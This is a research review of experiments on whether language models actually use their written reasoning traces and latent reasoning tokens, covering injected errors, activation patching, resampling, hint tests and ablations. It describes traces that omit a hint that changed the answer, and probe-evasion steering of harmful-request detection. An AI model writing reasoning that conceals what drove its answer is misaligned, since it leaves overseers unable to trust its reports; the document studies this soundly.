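Some corrections don't appear in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. They call this *silent error correction* and treat it as a form of unfaithfulness, because a reader who followed the written steps would not get the model's answer. But they accept that the answer may still depend on the faulty step, which specified what to calculate.

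In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked how well such tests identify individual unfaithful traces. They collected over 1,000 traces from four models, and two experts labelled each one as faithful or not. Adding mistakes to the traces worked fairly well on algebra. For Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score was 66.7, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged, up to a maximum of 100.) On biology questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 15.4, well below the 37.5 for random guessing. Shen and colleagues conclude that these tests are informative only if the edited step is causally important.

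The experts could not observe the models' internal processes either, so they labelled the traces by reading them. The scores therefore measure how well each test agrees with careful readers rather than how well it detects what a model used.

### Injected errors that the model never mentions

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models recover from errors in their own reasoning. They used GPT-5 to write the start of a reasoning trace that ended in an arithmetic error, then had four reasoning models continue from there. The models were Qwen3-4B and versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models first write a long private trace and then a final answer, which usually includes a short solution. Phan and colleagues checked the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately against the correct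 result.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error, subtracted 6 from 16, and calculated in its trace that she earns $20. Its final answer then gave 3 + 4 = 7, with 9 eggs remaining and the correct earnings of $18.

The R1 models gave the correct final answer despite a wrong trace in 55% to 77% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in 41% to 59% of cases on the harder MATH500 problems. On GSM8K, they corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases.

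Qwen3-4B, by contrast, explicitly corrected the error in the trace in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. These corrections are the clearest evidence against the usual interpretation, because they show that the model had read the error even though it often had no effect on the final answer.

The silent recoveries are harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues attribute them to a "hidden critique ability", by which the model detects the error internally. The model might instead have remembered the answer, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

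### Detecting an error or starting again

To test for memorization, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. To test whether the models had ignored the trace, they hid the question, leaving only the corrupted trace. They also tried starting the final answer with "Based on my thinking above", and ending the trace immediately after the error. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which a correct answer followed an uncorrected trace.

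| Model | Standard test | New problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to trace | Trace ends at error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 81 |
| R1-8B | 55 | 69 | 41 | 32 | 67 |
| R1-14B | 77 | 71 | 62 | 55 | 78 |
| R1-32B | 74 | 72 | 67 | 63 | 80 |

The new problems make it very unlikely that the models had simply memorised the answers. The problems keep the structure of the original solutions, so a model could still recognise the type of problem, but it would have to redo the arithmetic.

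Hiding the question is less conclusive. In Phan and colleagues' example, the trace repeats every number in the problem: 16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and $2 each, so a model can solve the problem again without seeing the question. Recovery in this condition shows that the model can take the numbers from the trace. It doesn't show where the model gets them when the question is visible, or that it detected the error before recalculating.

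Asking the model to refer to its trace doesn't prevent recalculation either. In the published example, R1-32B writes "Based on my thinking above" and then works through the problem from the beginning. This wording reduced recovery in all four models on GSM8K, and on MATH500 it lowered R1-32B's recovery rate from 54% to 32%. The drop makes more sense if some of the recoveries came from disregarding the trace than if the models recovered by checking it, because it is not obvious why pointing them to the trace would make checking less successful.

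The last column also fits recalculation. When the trace ends at the first error, the model has to solve most of the problem in its final answer, yet all four models did at least as well as in the standard test.

Some separate evidence supports error detection. Phan and colleagues averaged the models' activations over the final answer in runs with silent recovery, and subtracted the same average for runs with correct traces. They used the difference as a steering vector on ProcessBench, where models look for mistakes in written solutions. Adding the vector raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Steering with the embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

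So the vector is related to finding errors. But it comes from text where the model was already writing a solution that contradicted its trace. That contradiction would be there whether the model had detected the error first or had just redone the sum. A vector taken from the tokens immediately after the injected error would be better evidence. Another useful test would allow only a number as the final answer, leaving the model no room to write out a new solution.

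Models rarely recover from natural errors. On unedited GSM8K problems, they gave a correct answer after a wrong trace on only 0.2% to 1.9% of questions, or about 5% to 11% of the traces that ended wrongly. Phan and colleagues infer that models don't use their critique ability on their own errors.

However, the comparison is uneven, because most injected errors are simple slips on problems the model can normally solve, whereas natural errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. A model that misunderstands a question while reasoning will probably misunderstand it again in the final answer. The low rate is still evidence against the idea that models routinely ignore their traces and solve each problem afresh. A second attempt that ignored the trace should succeed more often than this, unless the two attempts nearly always fail together. A fairer test would take an error the model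 made on a question it usually gets right and insert it into another run on the same question.

The controls largely rule out memorised answers but not recalculation, and they show that the models can work from a corrupted trace. The possibility of recalculation has limited effect on how to read null results, because the explicit corrections already show that a model can read an error and give the same answer as before. An unchanged answer after a corrupted step is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the step.

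### Patching the hidden states of a trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched the model's hidden states and left the text unchanged. They ran a model on two versions of a prompt, one with reasoning text before the answer and one without. At a single layer, they copied hidden states from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning text in the other run. They measured D, the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer.

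As a placebo, they patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning text. C is the average fall over several such patches. If a patch raised the log-probability, they counted the fall as zero. The *CoT Mediation Index* (CMI) for that layer is

CMI = max(0, D − C) / max(D + C, 0.001)

unless D + C is less than 0.0001, in which case the CMI is 0. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) Some invented values show how the index behaves:

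| Fall from patching the reasoning text (D) | Fall from the placebo (C) | CMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0004 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.00009 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the floor turns a small effect into an exact zero. The floor is there to keep numerical noise from producing large scores, and an effect this small lowers the answer's probability by less than 0.01% of its value. The second row is more worrying because patching the reasoning text makes the answer about 20 times less likely, yet the CMI is zero because the placebo does equal damage. In the third row, the CMI is at its maximum even though the probability has fallen by only 0.2%. The CMI therefore indicates how specific the damage is to the reasoning text, but it is a poor guide to the size of the damage.

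The placebo also has a weakness, because a placebo patch at the question's tokens does nothing. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the hidden states there are the same in both runs. C therefore depends heavily on how many of the random positions come after the reasoning text.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues averaged CMI over all layers and over 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Across 11 models, the averages ranged from 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Averaging over layers makes local effects look small. A 36-layer model with the maximum CMI in one layer and zero in the rest would score only 0.028.

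Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that scores may also be low because the patch comes too late, after attention has copied information from the reasoning text to later positions. They therefore interpret a score near zero as meaning that no influence *remains* at those positions by that layer. The model may have bypassed the text completely or already copied information from it.

By the same argument, if the model uses the trace, an early patch should remove at least as much of the text's information as a late one, because less of that information has already moved elsewhere. If the damage came only from missing information, D should be largest in the early layers. But phi-2's average CMI was above zero only in the last three of its 32 layers. Either the placebo did as much damage as the real patch in the earlier layers, or the late patch did harm by inserting hidden states that didn't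 fit the rest of the computation.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how models use their own reasoning. In the StrategyQA prompts, the "reasoning" consisted of facts and other supporting material from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step". For ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the "reasoning" was only that phrase. Nearly all the scores for these ten questions were zero, as expected for text that contains no reasoning. The index might be more informative on traces that the models wrote themselves, with patches applied from the first layer onwards.

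### Testing one step at a time

A trace can matter as a whole even if many of its steps do not. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the change in the logit difference L between the correct answer and the best wrong one:

percentage lost = 100 × (L with the clean trace − L with the corrupted trace) / |L with the clean trace|

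If L falls from 8 to 2, the model has lost 75%. (Ye and colleagues first divide each L by a constant for the model in order to compare models, but the constant cancels out of this ratio.)

On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96% for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61% for Gemma 2 9B. On a set of logic puzzles, it was 84% for DeepSeek and 21% for Llama. For Gemma it was −52%, so corrupting and cutting the trace made the model more confident in the correct answer.

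Ye and colleagues interpret the negative result to mean that Gemma doesn't depend on the trace, since it got 99% of these puzzles right. But changing the trace altered the logit difference by about half its original size, so the trace does affect the model's output. It seems to have pulled the model away from an answer the model could reach without the trace.

They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage, and say that reasoning after it has little effect or even a harmful one. They place the horizon 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, but the positions they list range from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, which leaves no later steps to cut.

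The paper acknowledges that truncation makes a low score ambiguous. The model may not rely on the corrupted step, or the steps before it may already have been enough to reach the answer. A high score is ambiguous too, because the edit removes all the later steps as well as corrupting one. Comparing the corrupted trace with a clean trace cut at the same point would isolate the effect of the corruption.

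Barez and colleagues warn that removing or rewording a step may produce a trace that the model would never write. The model's answer may then change because the text is strange, even if the step didn't matter.

*Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, from 2025, avoid much of this problem by resampling. The researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. Every continuation is text the model could have written itself. If the final answers differ from those in runs that keep the sentence, or vary more, the sentence affected the answer.

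The difficulty is that the model may write the deleted idea again. Suppose a sentence says that a number must be even. With the sentence in place, the model solves the problem 90% of the time. Without it, 80 of 100 continuations state the same idea a few lines later, and 90% of these succeed. The other 20 never state it, and only 30% of them succeed. The overall success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

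Removing the sentence therefore seems to lower success by 12 percentage points, although success is 60 points lower when the idea is missing altogether. If the model had restated the idea every time, the experiment would have found no effect at all, even though the solution needs the idea.

This resembles the compensation among attention heads, except that the researcher can read the replacement in the text. The 60-point difference isn't a clean estimate of the idea's effect, because continuations that never mention it may have gone wrong for other reasons. Resampling again whenever the idea reappears, until it is gone from the whole trace, would give a better estimate. Even then, the model might use the idea without writing it down.

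### Causal use and honest explanation

A null result for one sentence supports, at most, the claim that the sentence is unused. Sentences in a trace may be redundant with one another, so a researcher has to remove the whole trace before concluding that none of it is used.

A model can use a trace that leaves out the real reason for its answer, so whether the model uses the trace is a separate question from whether the trace accurately explains how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test the second by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and never mentions the professor, they label the trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried three kinds of hint on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by this standard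 in every case.

They then measured how much of the hint's effect passed through those traces, using the natural indirect effect with the trace as the mediator. Suppose the model is given the plain question both times, and its probability for B is 10% after a trace written without the hint and 35% after a trace written with it. The indirect effect is then 25 percentage points. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three models and on all three sets of questions. The hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention the professor.

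In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the effect was the opposite of what was expected. Traces written with a hint hidden in the prompt's metadata made the hinted answer less likely, which is also causal use.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. To support this, they sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 traces. Extra samples made little difference in the small models when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

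If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would be about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) that at least one of 16 traces did so, but someone who read only one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Calling the trace incomplete is fair as a description of the model, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know why the model chose B.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider a trace faithful if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and the trace leaves out no important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound but don't strictly require it, since a trace can accurately report bad reasoning. The edits described above test only the first two conditions. A trace that leads the model towards B without mentioning the professor can meet both and still fail the third.

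A trace can also be accurate even if the model doesn't use it. A model might add two numbers internally, write down the same steps, and then answer from its internal result. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still show a reader how the model got it. This is why Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful.

A false statement in a trace also doesn't show whether the model used it. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) checked each step of 437 traces against the documents the models were supposed to reason from. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The rate may be different for ordinary traces, because the researchers chose traces on which automated judges disagreed. Some of the unsupported steps may have been irrelevant, and the models may have silently corrected others. A step can also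 contradict the document and still accurately report what the model relied on. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to correct the unsupported step and see whether the rest of the trace and the answer change.

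## Latent reasoning tokens

A researcher who edits a written reasoning trace can read what the model writes next and see, for example, whether it corrects an inserted mistake. Latent tokens are vectors, which can't be read this way, so most of the evidence about whether models use them comes from interventions. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, a model answers just as well with another question's latent tokens, or with none. In others, the model loses most of its accuracy when its latent tokens are removed.

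### How Coconut and CODI feed hidden states back

Most studies of text models examine Coconut, introduced earlier, and CODI. Both feed hidden vectors back as inputs instead of turning them into words. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write one latent step as

hₜ = F(E(x), e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where E(x) is the embedded question and e₁ to eₜ are the latent tokens so far. F runs the transformer and returns the hidden vector at the last position, and g prepares that vector for use as the next input. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, it is a small trained network. After a fixed number of latent tokens, usually five or six, a marker closes the latent block and the model writes its answer as text.

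The two systems also differ in training. Coconut replaces written steps, such as 10 × 3 = 30, with latent tokens in stages, as described earlier. CODI trains on written and latent solutions side by side, without stages, and pulls the hidden state at a key token in the latent solution towards its value in the written one.

Researchers can sometimes read intermediate results from latent tokens by converting the vectors into words or numbers from the model's vocabulary. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found 30, 40 and 70 this way for the problem above. But Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models that had no feedback loop, so readable numbers don't show that the answer depends on them.

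In both systems, the model can still attend to the question while it writes the answer, so it can use the question directly instead of relying on the latent tokens. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points out that latent tokens can be unnecessary for this reason even when they are highly informative.

### Swapping latent tokens between questions

If latent tokens carry the reasoning for a question, replacing them with another question's tokens should often change the answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this swap on Coconut versions of four models, using general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and also swapped written traces for comparison.

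| Model | Written trace: own, swapped | Latent tokens: own, swapped | Answers changed by latent swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

The first two pairs of figures are accuracies. Swapping written traces changed between 53% and 75% of answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

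The last column complicates this because the swap changed more than one answer in six in Llama 3 8B, even though accuracy hardly moved. The swap must therefore have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Some of these answers might have changed anyway if the model chose its words partly at random. Rerunning the questions without a swap would show how many.

A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues trained the models to use latent tokens on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, but tested them on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models had never learned to produce latent tokens that help with general knowledge, though they had probably learned to write useful traces about it long before this training. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what latent tokens do on the kind of task the models were trained on.

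Swapped written traces are also a demanding comparison, because a written trace often states its conclusion. A model that copied the letter from another question's trace would be right about 25% of the time on four-option questions. Llama 2 and Falcon 3 both scored close to 25%.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues steered the tokens instead of swapping them. They trained a probe to recognise harmful requests, then changed the hidden vectors just enough that the probe no longer classified the requests as harmful. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the output as intended in 50% of cases for written-trace tokens and 5% for latent tokens. In Qwen 2.5, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.9% and 9.6%. In Falcon 3, even steering every generated token worked only 9.4% of the time, so a failure on latent tokens there is weak evidence that they play no role. A written trace also usually has far more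 than five tokens, so steering it is a larger intervention.

### Visual latent tokens that hardly vary

Some models that answer questions about images also use latent tokens, in this case to represent an intermediate picture such as a close-up of the relevant object. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tokens change when the input changes and whether the answer changes when the tokens do.

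For the first test, they compared the latent tokens that a model produced for different images and questions. In all three models tested, tokens at the same position pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input, and were even more alike later in the latent block. For the second, they replaced every latent token in a model named Monet with the same fixed vector. Its score rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others.

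The second result partly follows from the first, because replacing a nearly constant vector with a constant changes little, as with the placeholder described earlier. Most replacements were also harmless in another model, Mirage. But when Li, Chen and colleagues set the latent tokens close to zero in the later of Mirage's two training stages, the model began to repeat itself and its performance collapsed.

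High similarity can also hide differences that matter. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a later layer that uses only the second coordinate would get opposite values from them. Li, Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by giving Monet its latent tokens without the image and asking 30 new questions about the same image regions. Monet answered 76.7% of them correctly with the image, but without it did worse than guessing from the question text alone. This suggests the tokens carried little visual information, although a model that always had the image during training may be unable to use the tokens without it.

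Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested a wider set of replacements on four models. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, random noise, or latent tokens made from part of an unrelated image. They also closed the latent block as soon as the model opened it, which removes the extra computation as well as the tokens. In another test, they supplied *oracle* latent tokens, computed directly from the image region the question is about. The table gives percentage accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions whose relevant regions are known. Monet appears twice, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after further reinforcement learning (RL).

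| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn (RL) | Monet (SFT) | Monet (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| From unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| Oracle | 63 | 77 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

In the SFT version of Monet, the effect of removing the latent tokens depends heavily on what replaces them. Accuracy falls from 76% to 41% when they are replaced with zeros, but it is 78% when the model skips them. The drop therefore comes from the zeros, not from missing information, and someone who tested only zeros could wrongly conclude that the model needs its latent tokens.

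Viveiros and colleagues argue that one uninformative replacement that preserves accuracy is enough to show that the model didn't need its own tokens. This reasoning is sound, as it was for total ablations earlier. However, the best of four noisy results will tend to look slightly better than it is. They also report that no model did significantly better with its own latent tokens than under every replacement, which doesn't rule out a small benefit.

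### A positive control with masked images

These null results are informative only if replacing the latent tokens would have an effect when a model uses them. To check this, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on images with the relevant region masked, but still supplied oracle latent tokens computed from that region, so the model could get the missing information only from those tokens. They compared this model with a LanteRn model trained on the original images and with models trained on dummy tokens that carried no information.

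| Latent tokens at test | Original images | Masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 75% |
| From unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Model trained with dummy tokens | 79% | 59% |

The replacements that had no effect on the ordinary model cut the other model's accuracy from 75% to about 60%. The control is well matched because only the masking differs between the two models, but it covers only one of the four architectures and only oracle tokens.

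An effect of 15 points is also much easier to detect than one of 2 or 3. With 300 test questions and accuracies near 79%, the 90% interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about 5 points either way if their errors were independent. It would be narrower if the model tends to fail on the same questions in both. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on latent tokens in the ordinary model, but not slight reliance.

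The dummy-token model also reached 79% on the original images, so close-ups add almost nothing when the whole image is available. This may explain why the ordinary model ignores its latent tokens, since using them would have done little to improve its performance during training.

### Bypass and collapse

Viveiros and colleagues distinguish two problems that can both produce null results. In *latent bypass*, the model's answer does not depend on its latent tokens. In *latent collapse*, the model generates nearly the same latent tokens for every input, so they carry little information about the input even if the model uses them.

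A task about rotating shapes shows collapse without bypass. The model sees a shape and a rotated copy, then has to choose which of four options applies the same rotation to a different shape. The oracle latent tokens come from a picture that demonstrates the rotation. After training on 4,000 examples, LanteRn got 86% right with oracle tokens, 33% with its own tokens, and 25%, which is chance, with zeros in place of the tokens.

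Suppose a researcher had tested this model only by replacing its own latent tokens with tokens from another example's picture. Accuracy would have fallen from 33% to 30%, which is within sampling error on 400 questions. This would look like bypass, but supplying good latent tokens raises accuracy by 53 points, so the model can use informative tokens even though it fails to generate them.

The opposite case also occurs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, trained a model whose latent tokens varied more between inputs, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with at least 0.96 for ILVR and Monet. It was also the most accurate of the latent visual models they compared. Yet replacing the contents of the tokens with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of the models. Making latent tokens more varied is therefore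 not enough to make a model use them. (The markers around the tokens did matter in some models, although they carry nothing about the question.)

In mediation terms, collapse breaks the link from the input to the latent tokens, and bypass breaks the link from the latent tokens to the answer. Oracle tokens help tell the two apart. If they raise accuracy, the second link works and the model's own tokens are the problem. On VisCoT, oracle tokens raised accuracy by at most 4 points in the existing models, whose own latent tokens were also very similar across inputs. Those models seem to have both problems, though an oracle token can also fail to help because the image already contains the same information.

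### Removing latent tokens on logic and arithmetic

The evidence that models use latent tokens comes mainly from arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues trained separate versions of GPT-2 small on arithmetic problems from GSM8K and on a graph task called ProsQA, then removed the latent tokens at test time. In ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "every zumpus is a jompus" and follows a chain of them to decide which category someone belongs to.

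| Model | Graph task: with latent tokens, without | Arithmetic: with latent tokens, without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

Removing the latent tokens made no difference to ordinary Coconut on the graph task but cut its accuracy on arithmetic by nearly four-fifths. The effect depends on the task, so the claim that "Coconut doesn't use its latent tokens" is too general.

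In the last row, removing the latent tokens unexpectedly improved arithmetic. This model's training had continued to include examples from different stages, some with written steps, so the model may write the steps out when it has no latent tokens. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similarly trained Coconut model did this when it had fewer latent tokens. The accuracy of 39.1% is also close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues found for GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning. If this explanation is right, the intervention replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning.

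Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same difference between tasks by ending the latent block early. Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent tokens to reach their usual answer on logic puzzles, but they needed at least some on arithmetic. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the logic puzzles.

They also tested whether latent tokens help when the training data are the same. They trained models that could answer either directly, after written reasoning, or after latent tokens. On logic puzzles, latent tokens improved accuracy over direct answers by at most 0.3 percentage points. On arithmetic, the difference was less than 1 point for Coconut. CODI gained 5.9 points from latent tokens when built on GPT-2 and lost 2.4 when built on Llama 3.2 1B.

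This makes the 28-point drop in ordinary Coconut harder to interpret. Its training never required it to answer directly, so removing the latent tokens also puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, GPT-2 trained only to answer directly got 16.8% of the arithmetic problems right, while Coconut without latent tokens got 7.7%. The ablation shows that this model needs its latent tokens, but not how well a similar model could do if it had learned to work without them.

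### Whether the answer follows the content

Removal also can't show whether the model depends on a latent token's content or only on a token being there. *CALR* (2026) separates tests of content, such as a swap or a fixed sequence, from tests of the interface, such as deletion. Deleting latent tokens can affect a model even when changing their content does not.

The most direct test of the latent tokens' content changes one number in a problem. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) ran this test on 824 pairs of problems, using models based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one example from the paper, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, or 19 if Ann is 8. The researchers put the latent tokens from the second problem into the first and checked whether the model answered 19.

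| Model | Keeps original answer | Gives another answer | Follows inserted reasoning | Follows, on pairs it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 19.2% |

The last column includes only pairs in which the model normally solves both problems. This restriction matters because inserted latent tokens can't lead to 19 if the model never worked out 19. On these pairs, CODI's answer followed the inserted tokens more than two-thirds of the time, while Coconut's did so much less often. General disruption would seldom produce exactly the other problem's answer, so the CODI result is good evidence that the model uses the content of its latent tokens on arithmetic.

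Ouali and colleagues also tested their own system, FLaRe, which starts from random noise and refines a whole block of latent tokens together. After the first stage of training, it solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell to 47.4% with an average latent block, 40.6% with no block, and 5.9% with the block from another question. The swap hurts more than removing the block because it supplies a wrong solution. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable drop when they made swaps in Coconut on general-knowledge questions.

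Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to compare how much information about the answer passes through the question and through the latent tokens. They ran the model on one problem, then on a second with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second. They calculated recovery as

recovery = 1 − KL after patching / KL before patching

where KL is the divergence from the output of the first run. If patching reduced the divergence from 2 to 0.5, for example, the recovery would be 0.75.

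On the graph task, patching the question recovered most of the original output, while patching the latent tokens recovered none of it. On arithmetic, patching all the latent tokens together recovered the most in Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the prompt came from another problem. Patching one latent token at a time recovered much less, so an experiment on single tokens would have underestimated their joint role.

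### The objection to "used or unused"

Aswal and colleagues object to classifying latent tokens as either used or bypassed, and think researchers should instead measure how strong the tokens' influence is and which directions in the tokens it comes from. A model may have several redundant circuits that can produce the same answer, so if it stays accurate after the latent tokens are removed, that doesn't show they had no influence while they were present.

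To do this, they looked for the directions in which a small change to a latent token would most affect the model's loss. They then rescaled the part of the token that lay along those directions:

h′ = h + (α − 1)Ph

where P projects the latent token h onto the sensitive directions. Setting α to 0 removes that part, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. They tested values up to 100, and used the same number of random directions as a control.

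On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part reduced accuracy in every model, while removing a random part had no effect. This is evidence that the models use their latent tokens, and that they rely on a small part of each one. On the graph task, removing the sensitive part did no harm, but strongly amplifying the sensitive directions changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random ones did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the graph model's latent tokens have a graded influence and are not strictly bypassed.

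The evidence for this conclusion is weaker on the graph task. Amplifying part of an activation by a large factor tests whether the answer *can* respond to that part, not whether it normally does. In addition, the control matches the number of directions but not the length of the change (α − 1)Ph, which is larger when more of the latent token lies along the chosen directions.

The patching results are also evidence against a hidden backup role, since the latent tokens failed to restore the answer when the question pointed to a different one. They don't fully rule it out, because the second question supplied a competing answer rather than none. By the definitions used here, the graph model's latent tokens are not idle if extreme values count, but no one has shown that they affect its answers at ordinary values.

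### Noise and single steps

Cui and colleagues tested four latent methods by adding random noise to the latent embedding just before the model wrote its answer. The noise vector was roughly 100 times as long as a typical latent token. Besides Coconut and CODI, they tested SIM-CoT, which trains each latent token so that a written step can be reconstructed from it, and CoLaR, which trains latent tokens to match compressed versions of the written tokens. The table gives accuracy without and with noise for models based on Llama 3.2 1B.

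| Method | Arithmetic: normal, noise | Logic: normal, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0%, 20.6% | 99.4%, 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6%, 27.5% | 100%, 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0%, 10.1% | 100%, 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2%, 3.3% | 98.2%, 60.9% |
| Written trace | 61.7%, 0.03% | 90.6%, 0.4% |

Coconut and CODI again depended on their latent tokens in arithmetic but not in logic. Cui and colleagues call the remaining accuracy evidence of *shortcuts*, routes from the question to the answer that skip the latent reasoning. CODI also solved about 30% of the arithmetic problems without any latent tokens, close to the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for the same base model trained to answer directly.

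The written trace is a poor standard of comparison here. The logic questions offer two options, so a model that could no longer reason but could still guess would score about 50%. A score of 0.4% suggests that noise in a word's embedding stopped the model from producing a proper answer at all.

CoLaR's results show that whether a model needs its latent tokens depends on more than the task. On the same logic puzzles that Coconut still solved with noise added, CoLaR lost 37 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger supervision during training, which forces the latent tokens to carry information. But SIM-CoT also has strong supervision and lost only 2.4 points, so supervision can't be the whole explanation. Greater dependence on latent tokens also didn't make CoLaR better, since it had the lowest accuracy on arithmetic without noise.

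Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent token at a time to zero, let the later ones recompute, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed their answers in 10% to 20% of cases or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, answers mostly changed in fewer than 10% of cases. The effect varied between positions and was often largest in the middle of the block. It was smaller in stronger base models, and usually smaller in CODI than in Coconut.

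The effects of single tokens can understate the importance of the whole block. Li, Bai and colleagues also measured how zeroing one latent token changed the answer they could decode at later ones. The main effect usually passed from each step to the next in written traces but often skipped several steps in latent blocks, so information may bypass the token a researcher ablates.

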